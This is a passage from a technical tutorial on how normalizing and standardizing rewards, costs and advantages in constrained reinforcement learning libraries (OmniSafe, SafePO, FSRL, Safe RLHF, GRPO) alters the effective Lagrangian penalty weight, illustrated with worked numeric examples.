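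Standardizing is supposed to make the choice of units irrelevant, but it can't do so once s falls below the floor of 0.01. The programmer from the previous section gives each hazard step a cost of 0.001. With 25 hazard steps per 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.00016, so the class divides by 0.01 instead, and a hazard step comes out as about 0.1. With a cost of 1 per hazard step, it would come out as 5.

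### Rare costs and the clip at 5

Standardizing was designed for quantities that vary around a typical value. A hazard cost is 0 on almost every step and 1 on a few. If the cost is 1 on a fraction p of steps, its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A cost of 1 therefore becomes

(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p),

and a cost of 0 becomes −√(p/(1 − p)). For a robot that exactly meets the limit of 25 hazard steps per 1,000, p is 0.025. A hazard step standardizes to √39, or about 6.2, which OmniSafe's wrapper clips to 5. A safe step becomes −0.16.

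Clipping begins when (1 − p)/p exceeds 5² = 25, which means p is below 1/26, or about 38 hazard steps per 1,000. Once the running statistics match the current policy, the wrapper therefore clips every hazard cost for any policy that meets the limit. It can also clip rewards. A bonus for entering a goal circle is all-or-nothing too, and if it were the only reward, the wrapper would clip it whenever the robot earned it on fewer than one step in 26.

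In episodes of fixed length, only the gap in normalized cost between a hazard step and a safe step affects the policy, because adding the same number to every step's cost doesn't change how policies compare. This gap, the effective cost scale a, would be 6.4 at p = 0.025 without the clip and is 5.2 with it, so clipping weakens the penalty by about 19%. As hazard steps become rarer, the unclipped gap grows without bound, while the clipped gap stays just above 5. For costs that are always 0 or 1, the clip therefore does little harm beyond changing the scale.

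Clipping normalized costs can distort their relative severity. Suppose a driving agent has a cost of 1 for touching a lane marking, which happens on 2% of steps, and a cost of 10 for a collision, which happens on 0.1%. The mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.345. After normalization, the cost of a lane touch is 2.9 higher than that of a safe step, and the cost of a collision is 29.0 higher. Clipping at 5 reduces the collision's difference to 5.1, less than twice that of a lane touch. The policy update would then favor one collision over two lane touches, although this raises the original cost from 2 to 10. A multiplier updated using the original cost would respond by raising the penalty on both, which would not correct their ratio.

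### Subtracting the mean when episodes vary in length

Subtracting a mean m from every reward lowers the total for an episode of T steps by mT. On the Goal task every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so all policies lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If T depends on the policy, however, the objective changes from J_R to

J_R − m·E[T],

where E[T] is the expected length of an episode. When the mean reward is positive, this puts a price on each further step. When it is negative, it pays the agent to keep the episode going.

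Suppose a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and the running mean reward is 1 point per step. A policy that earns 0.9 per step has an original return of 900 if it walks for 1,000 steps and 90 if it falls after 100. Subtracting the mean from each step's reward changes these returns to −100 and −10, so falling early looks better. An improving policy is partly protected because it usually earns more than its lifetime average, but the problem could appear if its performance temporarily drops.

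Subtracting the mean biases costs in the opposite direction, because each step without a cost now reduces the total. Suppose the mean cost is 0.1 per step. One policy incurs a cost of 1 on 10 steps of a 100-step episode, and another does so on 30 steps of a 1,000-step episode. Only the first is feasible under a limit of 25. Their centered totals are 10 − 10 = 0 and 30 − 100 = −70, so the policy update would treat the infeasible policy as much safer. Dividing by a standard deviation cannot correct the order. Gymnasium's wrapper avoids the problem by not subtracting the mean.

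OmniSafe's benchmark notes contain a hint of this. Normalizing observations always helped its on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience, but normalizing rewards did not, particularly on the Hopper and Walker2d running tasks. Episodes in both tasks end when the robot falls, which may explain the result. However, the notes report no test of this explanation, and they don't single out Ant and Humanoid, whose episodes can also end early. SafePO's documentation repeats the finding for the same two tasks. OmniSafe's unified benchmark settings switch off reward and cost normalization for all on-policy algorithms. The function that attaches the normalization wrappers has both on by default, but the configuration files override those defaults.

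### Drift as the policy becomes safer

Let s_R and s_C be the running standard deviations of single-step rewards and costs. If a library divides by both, then ρ = 1/s_R and a = 1/s_C, and the raw-unit penalty weight becomes

w = λs_R/s_C.

A constrained agent that learns well takes fewer costly steps over time, which changes the standard deviation of the cost, s_C. At a cost rate of 0.1, s_C is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. At a rate of 0.001, it is 0.0316, a drop of about 9.5-fold. If λ and s_R are unchanged, the penalty per unit of original cost, w, becomes about 9.5 times as large. For example, if only costs are normalized, a multiplier of 0.3 gives w = 1 at the first rate and w = 9.5 at the second.

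When costs are rare, any further improvement in safety increases the penalty, which pushes the policy to be safer still. If the policy becomes less safe again, s_C rises and the penalty shrinks just when it should grow. The multiplier must offset this decrease before it can correct the violation.

Above a rate of 0.5, the standard deviation rises as the rate falls. In OmniSafe's benchmark on HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO finished with a cost of 919 per 1,000 steps, and PPO-Lagrangian with a cost of 3.4. If a single run moved gradually from the first rate to the second, s_C would rise from 0.27 to 0.5 and then fall to 0.059. At a fixed multiplier, the penalty would first shrink by almost half and then grow more than eightfold.

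OmniSafe's clip removes most of this drift for binary costs. As the cost rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the gap between a costly step and a safe one grows from 3.3 to 5.0, a factor of 1.5 instead of the 9.5 without the clip. Weighting all past steps equally slows the drift further. If a run spends 1 million steps at a rate of 0.1 and the next 9 million at 0.001, the lifetime average rate is 0.0109 and the running standard deviation is 0.104, more than three times the standard deviation under the current policy. The running standard deviation depends on how long the agent took to become safe, so two runs that reach the same policy by different routes end up with different cost scales.

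According to Gymnasium's documentation, the scaling depends on past trajectories and will be wrong if the wrapper is new or the policy has changed recently. Resuming training from a saved policy with a new normalizer therefore changes ρ or a, even if every setting stays the same. OmniSafe saves its reward and cost normalizers so that users can restore them. If an algorithm learns from stored experience and the stored values are already normalized, identical events have different costs depending on when they occurred.

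### Ways to stop or slow the drift

One remedy is to collect statistics for a while and then freeze them. Gymnasium's wrapper has a switch for this, intended mainly for evaluation, and so does MASA's. OmniSafe's Normalizer has no such switch and updates its statistics on every call. Once the statistics are frozen, the normalizer applies a fixed scale, or a fixed shift and scale if it also subtracts a mean, so w changes only when λ does.

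The drawback is that the constant comes from an early, often nearly random policy. A robot that rarely reaches its goal during the warm-up has a small reward spread, and dividing by it makes later rewards very large. If the robot meets no hazards in that time, the cost spread is zero. OmniSafe's floor would then scale the cost of each later hazard step to 100 before clipping, and Gymnasium's formula, if applied to costs, would scale it to 10,000.

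A slow average lets the scale follow the policy but gives the multiplier time to compensate. How slow it needs to be follows from the multiplier update. Suppose the policy already sits at the limit of 25 hazard steps while the running statistics still reflect an earlier rate of 0.1. As s_C falls from 0.3 to 0.156, w would rise 1.9-fold unless λ fell by the same factor. A plain multiplier update lowers λ only when the cost is below the limit, so the cost has to stay there for as long as the drift continues. If the required w is 1 and the effective dual step size is 0.01, the average shortfall is

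ln(1.92)/(0.01 × number of updates).

Over 333 updates this is a negligible 0.2 hazard steps per episode, but over 20 updates it is 3.3. Slow drift is therefore mostly harmless once the multiplier is working well, though a slow average also takes a long time to discard unrepresentative data from early training.

The third option is to fix the constants before training. OmniSafe's benchmark uses a constant of 1, while Kwon and colleagues use the standard deviation of cost in each environment's training data. Fixed constants make runs comparable and λ easy to interpret. They are usually easy to choose for costs, because the designer already knows, for example, that a hazard step counts as 1 and that the limit is 25. They are harder to choose for rewards, because returns on running tasks grow from almost nothing to thousands, and no single divisor suits both early and late training. For constrained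 training, it therefore seems sensible to keep costs on a fixed scale even if rewards need a scale that updates during training.

### What the critics have to predict

The scale of rewards and costs also determines the scale of the critics' targets. Multiplying all costs by a factor a multiplies the cost critic's targets by a and, at the same relative accuracy, its squared error by a². This matters little when the reward and cost critics are separate networks with separate optimizers, because Adam cancels most of the change in gradient size. However, larger targets are still further from the critic's initial predictions, which are near zero.

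It matters much more when networks share layers. Suppose one network predicts both reward and cost, and the two squared errors are initially equal. Multiplying costs by 10 raises the cost error's share of the loss from 50% to 99%. The gradient from the cost output into the shared layers grows at least tenfold at first, and a hundredfold once that output's weights have also grown tenfold. The shared layers then learn features that are useful mainly for predicting cost.

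In practice, rewards may instead be much larger than costs. In OmniSafe's benchmark, PPO-Lagrangian's final return on HalfCheetah was 2,946, or about 2.9 points of reward per step, compared with 0.0034 units of cost per step. With γ = 0.99, typical predictions of the discounted totals would be about 295 for reward and 0.34 for cost. If a shared network predicted both with the same percentage error, the squared error for reward would be more than 700,000 times the squared error for cost. The cost critic would learn almost nothing, so the policy update would have no reliable cost advantages to multiply by λ.

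Separate networks can still affect each other's updates. The PPO-Lagrangian class in FSRL, another library for safe reinforcement learning, accepts a list of critics but takes a single optimizer. It weights the critics' loss by 0.25 and offers an optional cap on gradient length. When such a cap applies to the policy and the critics together, a large cost-critic gradient also shortens the policy's step. Adam can compensate for a constant reduction, but not for one that varies with the critic's errors.

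An older technique called PopArt normalizes the critic's targets without touching rewards or costs. Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for Atari games, whose scores differ by orders of magnitude. Earlier agents had coped by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, which made large and small prizes look the same. PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets and trains the network on standardized ones. The network's last layer computes a standardized prediction vᵀh + b, where h is the output of the layer before, v a vector of weights and b a bias. The prediction in original units is

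σ(vᵀh + b) + μ.

Whenever the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, this prediction would jump even though the critic had learned nothing new. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment:

- v′ = (σ/σ′)v
- b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Substituting these into the prediction formula gives σ(vᵀh + b) + μ again. For example, with μ = 2.5 and σ = 1, a standardized output of 0.5 means a predicted cost of 3. If the statistics change to μ′ = 1 and σ′ = 0.5, the adjusted layer outputs 4, and the predicted cost is still 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3.

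The cost critic learns from normalized targets of a manageable size, and the algorithm converts its predictions back to original units before computing advantages, so w remains equal to λ. Drift in μ and σ therefore changes how the critic learns but not the strength of the penalty. If a wrapper normalizes costs at the environment's output instead, drift changes both.

### Learned rewards and costs for language models

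A language model's reward usually has no natural unit at all, because it comes from another neural network. In *Safe RLHF*, whose multiplier rule appeared in the previous section, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. A reward model R learns from the first set of comparisons by minimizing

−log σ(R(better) − R(worse)),

where σ now stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Only differences enter this loss, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing, and a reward of zero has no meaning. The size of the differences does have one. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the first response, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance.

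If every annotator orders a pair the same way, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so only the length of training limits the gap. In its second and third rounds, *Safe RLHF* added a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared score, which it had not used in the first. With this penalty, the combined loss for a single pair with a unanimous ordering is lowest at a gap of about 3.9, with scores near 1.95 and −1.95. A setting in the reward model's training can thus act as a reward scale ρ, so changing it may also require changing the multiplier's learning rate. *Safe RLHF* raised that rate from 0.01 to 0.04 in the round that introduced the penalty, but it gives no reason, and the cost limit changed too.

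The cost model differs in that zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful responses. Annotators also label each response as safe or harmful, and the loss has extra terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. The cost models in the second and third rounds still put about 15% of test responses on the wrong side. A normalizer that subtracted the mean would shift the costs so that zero no longer marked this boundary. If responses had an average cost of 2 early in training, subtracting 2 would make a clearly harmful policy appear to meet a limit of zero exactly.

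The paper describes no normalization of either score, but the project's code includes an option for it. The option appears in a standalone file that a user posted in *Example Code Doesn't Work*, a Hugging Face thread, after evanfrick asked how to run one of the released models. The file is copied mostly from the project's repository, and the option is off by default. When a user turns it on and selects a type of running average, the code subtracts the mean from rewards and divides them by their standard deviation. It divides costs without subtracting their mean, so zero stays at zero, and it does not normalize critics' outputs. The average can cover the model's whole training or give recent batches more weight, with a default momentum of 0.9. The code updates these statistics only in training mode and saves them with the model, so a scoring model in evaluation mode applies constants that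 stay fixed while the policy learns.

Subtracting the mean from rewards is also safer here than on a walking task. *Safe RLHF* gives the reward model's score once, at the last token of a response. A shift therefore changes every response's total by the same amount, regardless of its length.

Dividing the costs still requires dividing the limit by the same number. This doesn't change the first round's limit of zero, but the later rounds used a limit of −3. Dividing the costs by a standard deviation of 2 without also dividing that limit would in effect enforce a limit of −6 on the original costs.

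A third signal makes the scale of learned rewards matter even at the optimum. *Safe RLHF* penalizes the policy for moving away from the model it started from, using a coefficient β = 0.1 on the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response. Half of this penalty goes into the reward and half into the cost, and the algorithm divides the policy's loss by 1 + λ. With K for the log-ratio, the policy is in effect trained on

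(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)K.

The split keeps the coefficient on K at 0.05 for every value of λ, but rescaling the scores does not rescale K. If both scores become ten times as large, a deviation of K = 20 still subtracts only 1 point, so the best policy moves further from the starting model. Rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged only if β grows by the same factor.

In *Safe RLHF*, the learned reward and cost scores had fairly similar scales even without normalization. The paper compared its learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost between 0.01 and 100. Among the fixed weights, 1 and 2 gave the best balance, while those of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. The learned multiplier did better than any of them. The workable weights were probably near 1 because both models learn mainly from the same kind of comparison loss. Over three rounds,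 the share of responses that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Normalization evidently wasn't necessary here, but there would be no reason to expect such similar scales from a reward model and a cost model trained with different losses or penalties.

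## Standardizing reward and cost advantages separately

An algorithm can also rescale reward and cost after turning them into advantages. PPO code commonly subtracts the mean from a batch of reward advantages and divides the result by their standard deviation. If reward is the only signal, the division changes the length of the policy's step but not its direction. If there is also a cost term, the division changes how much the penalty counts relative to reward. Only some libraries divide the cost advantages as well.

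### Why PPO code standardizes advantages

A typical reward advantage might be 0.05 in one task and 50 in another, and it can change severalfold as the policy improves, while other settings stay fixed. The SafePO library's README, *Safe Policy Optimization*, lists a default cap of 40 on gradient length, which gradients might hit constantly or never, depending on the size of the advantages. An entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping actions varied, loses relative weight as advantages grow. Adam cancels a constant change of scale, but its running averages lag when the scale changes from batch to batch.

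Standardized reward advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in every task and at every stage of training, so the same settings work in more cases. RLinf's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a documentation page for a framework that trains robots and language models, lists standardization among the core settings "recommended not to change". The choice still affects results. *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a paper on training language models, notes that newer advantage functions are difficult to compare because they change both the overall gradient scale and which problems receive gradient.

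Subtracting the mean is the less consequential half of the operation. For any constant b, the average of b∇_θ log π_θ over the policy's own actions is

b Σ π_θ ∇_θ log π_θ = b ∇_θ Σ π_θ = b ∇_θ 1 = 0,

so shifting every advantage by b leaves the expected gradient unchanged at the start of a policy update. Subtracting a mean from the rewards themselves is riskier, because it can change the objective when episodes vary in length.

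A post on Lightrun, a troubleshooting site for programmers, objects even to centering advantages. The objection concerns generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to compute them. For cost, GAE starts from the critic's prediction error at each step,

δ_t = c_t + γV_C(s_(t+1)) − V_C(s_t),

where c_t is the cost and V_C the cost critic's prediction. It then adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

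A_C = δ_t + γν δ_(t+1) + (γν)² δ_(t+2) + …

The decay factor ν is usually written λ, but here λ is the multiplier. Steps near the end of an episode have fewer errors to add. If most errors are positive, early steps therefore get larger advantages than late ones, and subtracting the mean makes the late ones negative. According to the post, this makes no intuitive sense and might hurt performance.

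The effect is probably small in long episodes. With SafePO's defaults of γ = 0.99 and ν = 0.95, γν is 0.94, so an error 18 steps ahead counts a third as much as one at the current step. On the Goal task, only the last few dozen of 1,000 steps are much affected. The lower advantages at those steps also average out over the available actions, so they add noise without changing the target. The noise could matter more in short episodes or small batches.

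### Three conventions and their penalty weights

Suppose the environment multiplies rewards by ρ and costs by a. The advantages are then ρA_R and aA_C, with standard deviations ρσ_R and aσ_C. The means don't affect the penalty weight, so the formulas below omit them.

If the code scales neither advantage, w is λa/ρ, as in the earlier derivation.

If it standardizes reward and only centers cost, ρ cancels from the reward term:

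A_R/σ_R − λaA_C = (1/σ_R)[A_R − λaσ_R A_C], so w = λaσ_R.

If it standardizes both, a cancels from the cost term as well:

A_R/σ_R − λA_C/σ_C = (1/σ_R)[A_R − (λσ_R/σ_C)A_C], so w = λσ_R/σ_C.

The multiplier update normally uses the episode's total cost, which none of these steps change. If the cost exceeds its limit by g = J_C − d in original units, a plain update still changes λ by ηag. Multiplying that change by w/λ gives the effective dual step size.

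| Treatment of advantages | Weight w | Effective dual step size | λ needed at the optimum | Speed with rewards × 10 | Speed with costs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither scaled | λa/ρ | ηa²/ρ | ρλ⋆/a | 10 times slower | 100 times faster |
| Reward standardized, cost centered | λaσ_R | ηa²σ_R | λ⋆/(aσ_R) | no change | 100 times faster |
| Both standardized | λσ_R/σ_C | ηaσ_R/σ_C | λ⋆σ_C/σ_R | no change | 10 times faster |

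Standardizing reward therefore removes ρ everywhere. With a plain multiplier update, the speed still depends on the cost scale a even when the code standardizes both advantages, because the update uses the violation in the environment's cost units. Using Adam on λ removes this last factor of a, and w then moves by about ησ_R/σ_C per update as long as the violation keeps its sign and size. Of these combinations, only standardizing both advantages and using Adam makes both units irrelevant, provided the limit scales with the costs.

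If a wrapper scales the cost by a but the multiplier update uses the unscaled cost, as in OmniSafe, then a affects the penalty but not the measured violation. The effective dual step size becomes ηaσ_R when cost advantages are only centered and ησ_R/σ_C when they are standardized.

Standardization removes the units but introduces σ_R and σ_C, which depend on the policy. The step sizes in the table are for fixed σ_R and σ_C, but both change during training, which changes w even without a multiplier update. If σ_R doubles as the robot finds more goals, the penalty per hazard step doubles at the same λ.

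The size of σ_C depends strongly on how often costs occur. Suppose hazard steps occurred independently on a fraction p of steps, and the cost critic predicted the same value everywhere. GAE would then give

σ_C = √(p(1 − p)) / √(1 − 0.94²),

or about 2.9 times the standard deviation of a single step's cost. That is 0.70 at 60 hazard steps per 1,000, 0.46 at 25 and 0.09 at 1. Real hazard steps come in runs, which raises σ_C, while a good critic foresees some of them, which lowers it.

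Suppose a robot rarely touches hazards, with σ_R = 2, σ_C = 0.1, λ = 1 and both signals in original units. Then w is 1 if the code scales neither advantage, 2 if it standardizes only reward, and 20 if it standardizes both. For an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.2, standardizing reward but only centering cost gives a combined advantage of 2/2 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the policy update makes the action more likely. Standardizing both gives 2/2 − 0.2/0.1 = −1, so the update makes it less likely.

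The speed at which w changes is scaled by the same factors. With η = 0.01, a violation of one hazard step per episode raises λ by 0.01 each update, but w rises by 0.01, 0.02 or 0.2. If the correct exchange rate is 1 point per hazard step, λ has to reach 1, 0.5 or 0.05. Starting near zero, λ would need about 29, 15 or 2 updates to get there using Adam with a learning rate of 0.035.

### A cost's path through OmniSafe

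OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian matches the middle row of the table when the option to standardize reward is on, although its documentation suggests the last row. Tracing a single cost through the source code shows this.

Suppose the Point robot enters a hazard and incurs a cost of 1. OmniSafe's adapter class, which runs the environment, adds the original cost to the episode's total and stores the cost that came out of the wrappers in a buffer. These two costs are equal unless the user has turned on cost normalization.

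When an episode ends, its total goes into a log that averages the last 50 entries, a window set in OmniSafe's base policy-gradient class. The example configuration in the guide to Lagrangian methods collects 20,000 steps per batch, which is 20 episodes of the Goal task, so the average covers two and a half batches.

The PPO-Lagrangian class in OmniSafe uses this average to update the multiplier λ before it updates the policy, so each policy update uses a λ that reflects the newest batch. For example, if λ is 0.50 and the logged average is 60 against a limit of 25, a plain gradient step with η = 0.01 raises λ to 0.85. The OmniSafe guide instead describes the multiplier update as coming after all policy updates.

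The code uses GAE to compute a cost advantage from the stored cost. If the user has set a fixed penalty coefficient, which is zero by default in the buffer class, the code also subtracts the cost multiplied by that coefficient from the reward at this point.

The code then prepares the whole batch before splitting it into minibatches. OmniSafe's buffer for parallel environments pools the advantages from all of them. If the reward option is on, each reward advantage x becomes

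(x − mean)/(standard deviation + 10⁻⁸).

If the cost option is on, the code subtracts the mean from each cost advantage. The function that computes the statistics also returns a standard deviation for cost, but the code discards it.

The comments in the same file describe how the code standardizes reward advantages, then say that "the same trick is applied to the advantages of the cost." The option's name, standardized_cost_adv, also suggests dividing by the standard deviation. However, OmniSafe's single-environment buffer also only centers cost advantages, so the mismatch isn't limited to one file.

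Finally, the policy update combines the two advantages into (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), where the division leaves w unchanged.

Suppose the step into the hazard has a reward advantage of 3, in a batch with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and a cost advantage of 1.1, in a batch with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.7. The code subtracts the mean from both but divides only the reward by its standard deviation, so both become 1. With λ = 0.85, the combined advantage is (1 − 0.85)/1.85 = 0.08, which slightly encourages the step. Also dividing the cost by 0.7, as the comments suggest, would give (1 − 0.85 × 1.43)/1.85 = −0.12 and discourage it.

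The single-environment buffer class sets both options to False by default, but training doesn't use those defaults. The policy-gradient class takes both values from the algorithm's configuration and passes them to the buffer for parallel environments, which has no defaults of its own. The value of w depends only on the reward option, not on whether the code centers costs. It is λaσ_R when the reward option is on and λa/ρ when it is off.

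### SafePO, safety-starter-agents and FSRL

SafePO's documentation gives the same final formula as OmniSafe, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), and updates λ with Adam from the total cost of recent episodes. In the README, the options to standardize reward and cost advantages are both on by default. It is unclear from the cost option's name whether SafePO divides by σ_C, since OmniSafe uses the same word for centering alone. A user can check by printing the standard deviation of the cost advantages just before the policy update, which should be 1 in every batch if the code divides by σ_C.

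OpenAI's safety-starter-agents, the code that accompanied Safety Gym, doesn't normalize observations or rewards in its PPO variant, according to SourcePulse's summary of the repository, *safety-starter-agents*. So in the experiments by Ray and colleagues, nothing rescaled the signals before the advantages were computed. Their paper doesn't describe how the code scales cost advantages, so its multipliers could mean λ, λσ_R or λσ_R/σ_C points per hazard step. Finding out which would require checking the repository's buffer code.

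FSRL standardizes reward and cost advantages separately. By default, its PPO-Lagrangian class subtracts the mean from each critic's advantages and divides by their standard deviation. With several costs, each has its own divisor, so the weight on cost i is λ_i σ_R/σ_(C,i).

FSRL also computes these statistics for each minibatch, so w differs between gradient steps even though λ doesn't. Its code applies PPO's clipping to the reward term but not to the cost term, so after a few gradient steps some actions still contribute a cost gradient but no longer a reward gradient. The formula λσ_R/σ_C is therefore exact only before clipping begins, and the penalty's relative influence can grow during a policy update.

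FSRL computes its multiplier, λ, from unstandardized training cost. It uses the kind of controller that Stooke and colleagues proposed, with default gains of 0.05 on the current violation, 0.0005 on the running sum of violations and 0.1 on any increase since the last update. Starting from zero, a violation of 35 hazard steps sets λ to 1.75 + 0.0175 + 3.5 = 5.27. If the violation stays at 35, the next update lowers λ to 1.79 because the violation has not increased.

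With σ_R = 2 and σ_C = 0.7, these multipliers correspond to penalties of about 15 and 5 points per hazard step. If σ_C were 0.1, the same λ would give a penalty seven times as large. Gains that work for one cost rate may therefore be too large for a lower one.

| Library | Cost advantages | Statistics from | Multiplier update |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | centered, if the option is on | the whole batch | any PyTorch optimizer, using original episode cost |
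| SafePO | "standardized" by default, which may mean only centered | not specified in the README | Adam, using total episode cost |
| FSRL | standardized by default | each minibatch | three-term controller, using training cost |

### When costs almost vanish

The main argument against dividing by σ_C is that it enlarges the critic's errors when there are few real costs. Suppose a measured cost advantage is the sum of a true part, with standard deviation s, and an independent error with standard deviation e. Then

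σ_C = √(s² + e²),

and after division the error has a standard deviation of e/√(s² + e²). As the true part disappears, this approaches 1, however small the error was originally.

For example, suppose e is 0.02. When s is 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 after division, and most of the cost signal is real. When s falls to 0.001, the error's standard deviation after division is almost exactly 1. At λ = 1, the policy update then gives this noise as much influence as the entire reward signal. If the costs were centered but not divided, the noise at the same λ would be 0.02, a fiftieth of the reward signal.

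That comparison is somewhat unfair to standardization, because the same λ gives a larger penalty when costs are standardized. To start from the same w at s = 0.1, a run with standardized costs would need λ = 0.102 if a run with centered costs used λ = 1. When s falls to 0.001, the noise is 0.102 with standardized costs and 0.02 with centered ones. The noise is still five times as large with standardization, but it is now only a tenth of the reward signal.

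Dividing the cost advantages by a small standard deviation enlarges their true part and their error equally, so the cost signal doesn't become less accurate. But the reward term stays the same size, so a cost term that is mostly error makes up more of the policy update.

The multiplier update also limits the damage when the cost limit is loose. If the robot's cost is far below the limit of 25, λ falls with every update until the penalty and its noise disappear. This protection is missing under a limit of 0.5 hazard steps per episode, because the penalty has to stay active to hold the cost down, and most batches contain very few hazard steps from which to estimate it. The risk is therefore greatest for strict limits on rare events, which are common in safety applications.

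Computing σ_C from minibatches makes this worse. Suppose one step in 1,000 is a hazard step and each minibatch has 64 steps, the size SafePO lists for PPO. Through GAE, each hazard step has a sizable effect on the cost advantages of that step and the 17 before it, so about 1.8% of all steps are affected. About 31% of random minibatches (0.982⁶⁴) contain none of these steps. Their σ_C is small, so dividing by it enlarges advantages that are mainly error. When a minibatch contains a hazard step, σ_C is larger and the division shrinks the useful signal.

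Many implementations add a small constant, such as 10⁻⁸, to the divisor. This prevents division by zero, but a critic's errors are usually far larger than the constant, so it doesn't stop standardization from amplifying them. FSRL adds no constant, so a minibatch of identical cost advantages would produce an undefined result. This should seldom happen, because neural networks rarely predict exactly the same cost everywhere.

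Two changes would help more. The first is to divide by max(σ_C, f), where f is a floor in cost units. When σ_C is below f, the code divides by a constant, which is equivalent to centering the costs and changing their unit. The second is to use a moving average. ProtoMotions, a library for training simulated characters, can normalize advantages with a moving mean and standard deviation instead of one batch's. If the newest batch had a weight of 0.1 in that average, a single batch in which σ_C dropped from 0.1 to 0.02 would raise w by 9% instead of fivefold. A moving average wouldn't help if costs stayed rare, so a strict limit would still need the floor.

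Standardizing reward has a similar weakness, and OmniSafe shares it. In a task with rare rewards, σ_R may be only 0.02 before the robot finds its first goals. With centered costs, λ = 1 then gives w = 0.02, so errors in the reward advantages can outweigh real costs.

### Comparing multipliers across tasks

The reason to divide by σ_C is that λ then has the same meaning in every task. At λ = 1, a cost advantage one standard deviation above average lowers an action's combined advantage by as much as a reward advantage one standard deviation above average raises it. The OmniSafe guide lists the need for different hyperparameters in different tasks as a problem with Lagrangian methods, and a unitless multiplier should reduce that need.

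Standardizing the cost advantages removes differences that come only from the units of cost. With Adam on λ, the two programmers who count a hazard step as 1 and as 0.001 would get essentially identical runs. If the costs were only centered, the second programmer's penalty would start a thousand times smaller, and each Adam step would change it a thousand times less.

Standardizing both advantages removes their units, but the correct multiplier can still differ between tasks. It becomes λ⋆σ_C/σ_R, which is the same in two tasks only if λ⋆ is proportional to σ_R/σ_C, and nothing guarantees that. Spoor and colleagues used balanced gradients, which also remove the units, and their fixed multipliers for a limit of 25 still varied sixfold.

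Even within one task, a standardized multiplier can be misleading. Suppose tightening the limit from 25 hazard steps to 1 triples the exchange rate from 1 to 3, while σ_C falls from 0.46 to 0.09 and σ_R stays at 2. The required λ falls from 0.23 to about 0.14. Someone comparing only the multipliers would conclude that avoiding a hazard step now means giving up less reward, when it actually means giving up three times as much.

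Centering with a fixed cost unit therefore looks better for strict limits and rare costs. Standardizing costs seems more useful for running many tasks with one set of defaults, provided costs are fairly frequent and the divisor has a minimum value. With costs in original units, a fair test of this would multiply both λ₀ and η by a typical σ_C when it turns division on. Otherwise, at σ_C = 0.1, division would also make the penalty and its rate of change ten times larger.

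### Recovering the exchange rate

A learned multiplier can still yield the exchange rate in points of reward per unit of cost. Once training has settled with the cost at its limit, w should be close to λ⋆. The three formulas for w then convert the learned value λ̂:

- neither scaled: λ⋆ ≈ λ̂a/ρ
- reward standardized, cost centered: λ⋆ ≈ λ̂aσ_R
- both standardized: λ⋆ ≈ λ̂σ_R/σ_C

With σ_R = 2 and σ_C = 0.1, a learned multiplier of 0.05 on standardized advantages penalizes each hazard step by 1 reward point. If the code standardizes reward advantages but only centers cost advantages, a multiplier of 0.5 gives the same penalty.

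These standard deviations have to come from the advantages before division and be in original units. If the environment has already rescaled the signals, a program will measure s_R = ρσ_R and s_C = aσ_C instead. The formula for standardized advantages then becomes

λ⋆ ≈ λ̂ × (s_R/s_C) × (a/ρ).

Multiplying rewards by 10 and costs by 0.04 would make the measured values in this example 20 and 0.004. Their ratio is 5,000, and 0.05 × 5,000 × 0.004 is again 1.

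OmniSafe logs the multiplier but not σ_R, so its standard log isn't enough for this conversion. Users need to record σ_R where the buffer computes it. In FSRL, they need to record σ_R/σ_C for each minibatch and average the ratios.

Averaging the per-batch values of w is also better than calculating w from separate averages of λ, σ_R and σ_C. For example, two batches might both have σ_R = 2, with λ = 0.08 and σ_C = 0.08 in the first and λ = 0.04 and σ_C = 0.16 in the second. Their weights are 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25. The separate averages give 0.06 × 2/0.12 = 1, which is 20% too low.

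The result is only an estimate if λ is still oscillating or the policy hasn't adjusted to it. It can be checked by training at a slightly higher and a slightly lower limit and dividing the difference in return by the difference in cost, which should give about the same number. On the Point robot's Goal task, Spoor and colleagues' results at limits of 10 and 25 gave about 1 point of return per hazard step. If σ_C were about 0.46 at the limit of 25, applying the formula for standardized costs to code that only centers them would give about 2 instead.

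## Combining signals before or after standardization

When the policy is a large language model, PPO's critic is often a second model of similar size, so training takes much more memory and computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics, works without a critic. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them using the group's mean and standard deviation. If attempts have costs as well as rewards, an algorithm can combine the two before or after dividing by a standard deviation, and the order affects how much influence the multiplier has.

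### Two orders

From one starting point, such as a math problem or a traffic scene, GRPO samples G answers or trajectories from the current policy. If attempt i earns a total reward of R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R))/σ_R,

where the mean and σ_R come from the group. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and σ_R is 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. All tokens in an answer share its advantage. The policy update uses PPO's clipped objective, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

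Now let attempt i also have a total cost C_i. One option is to combine first and standardize the result:

S_i = R_i − λC_i, A_i = (S_i − mean(S))/σ_S,

where σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined score. The other is to standardize each signal and then combine:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R))/σ_R − λ(C_i − mean(C))/σ_C.

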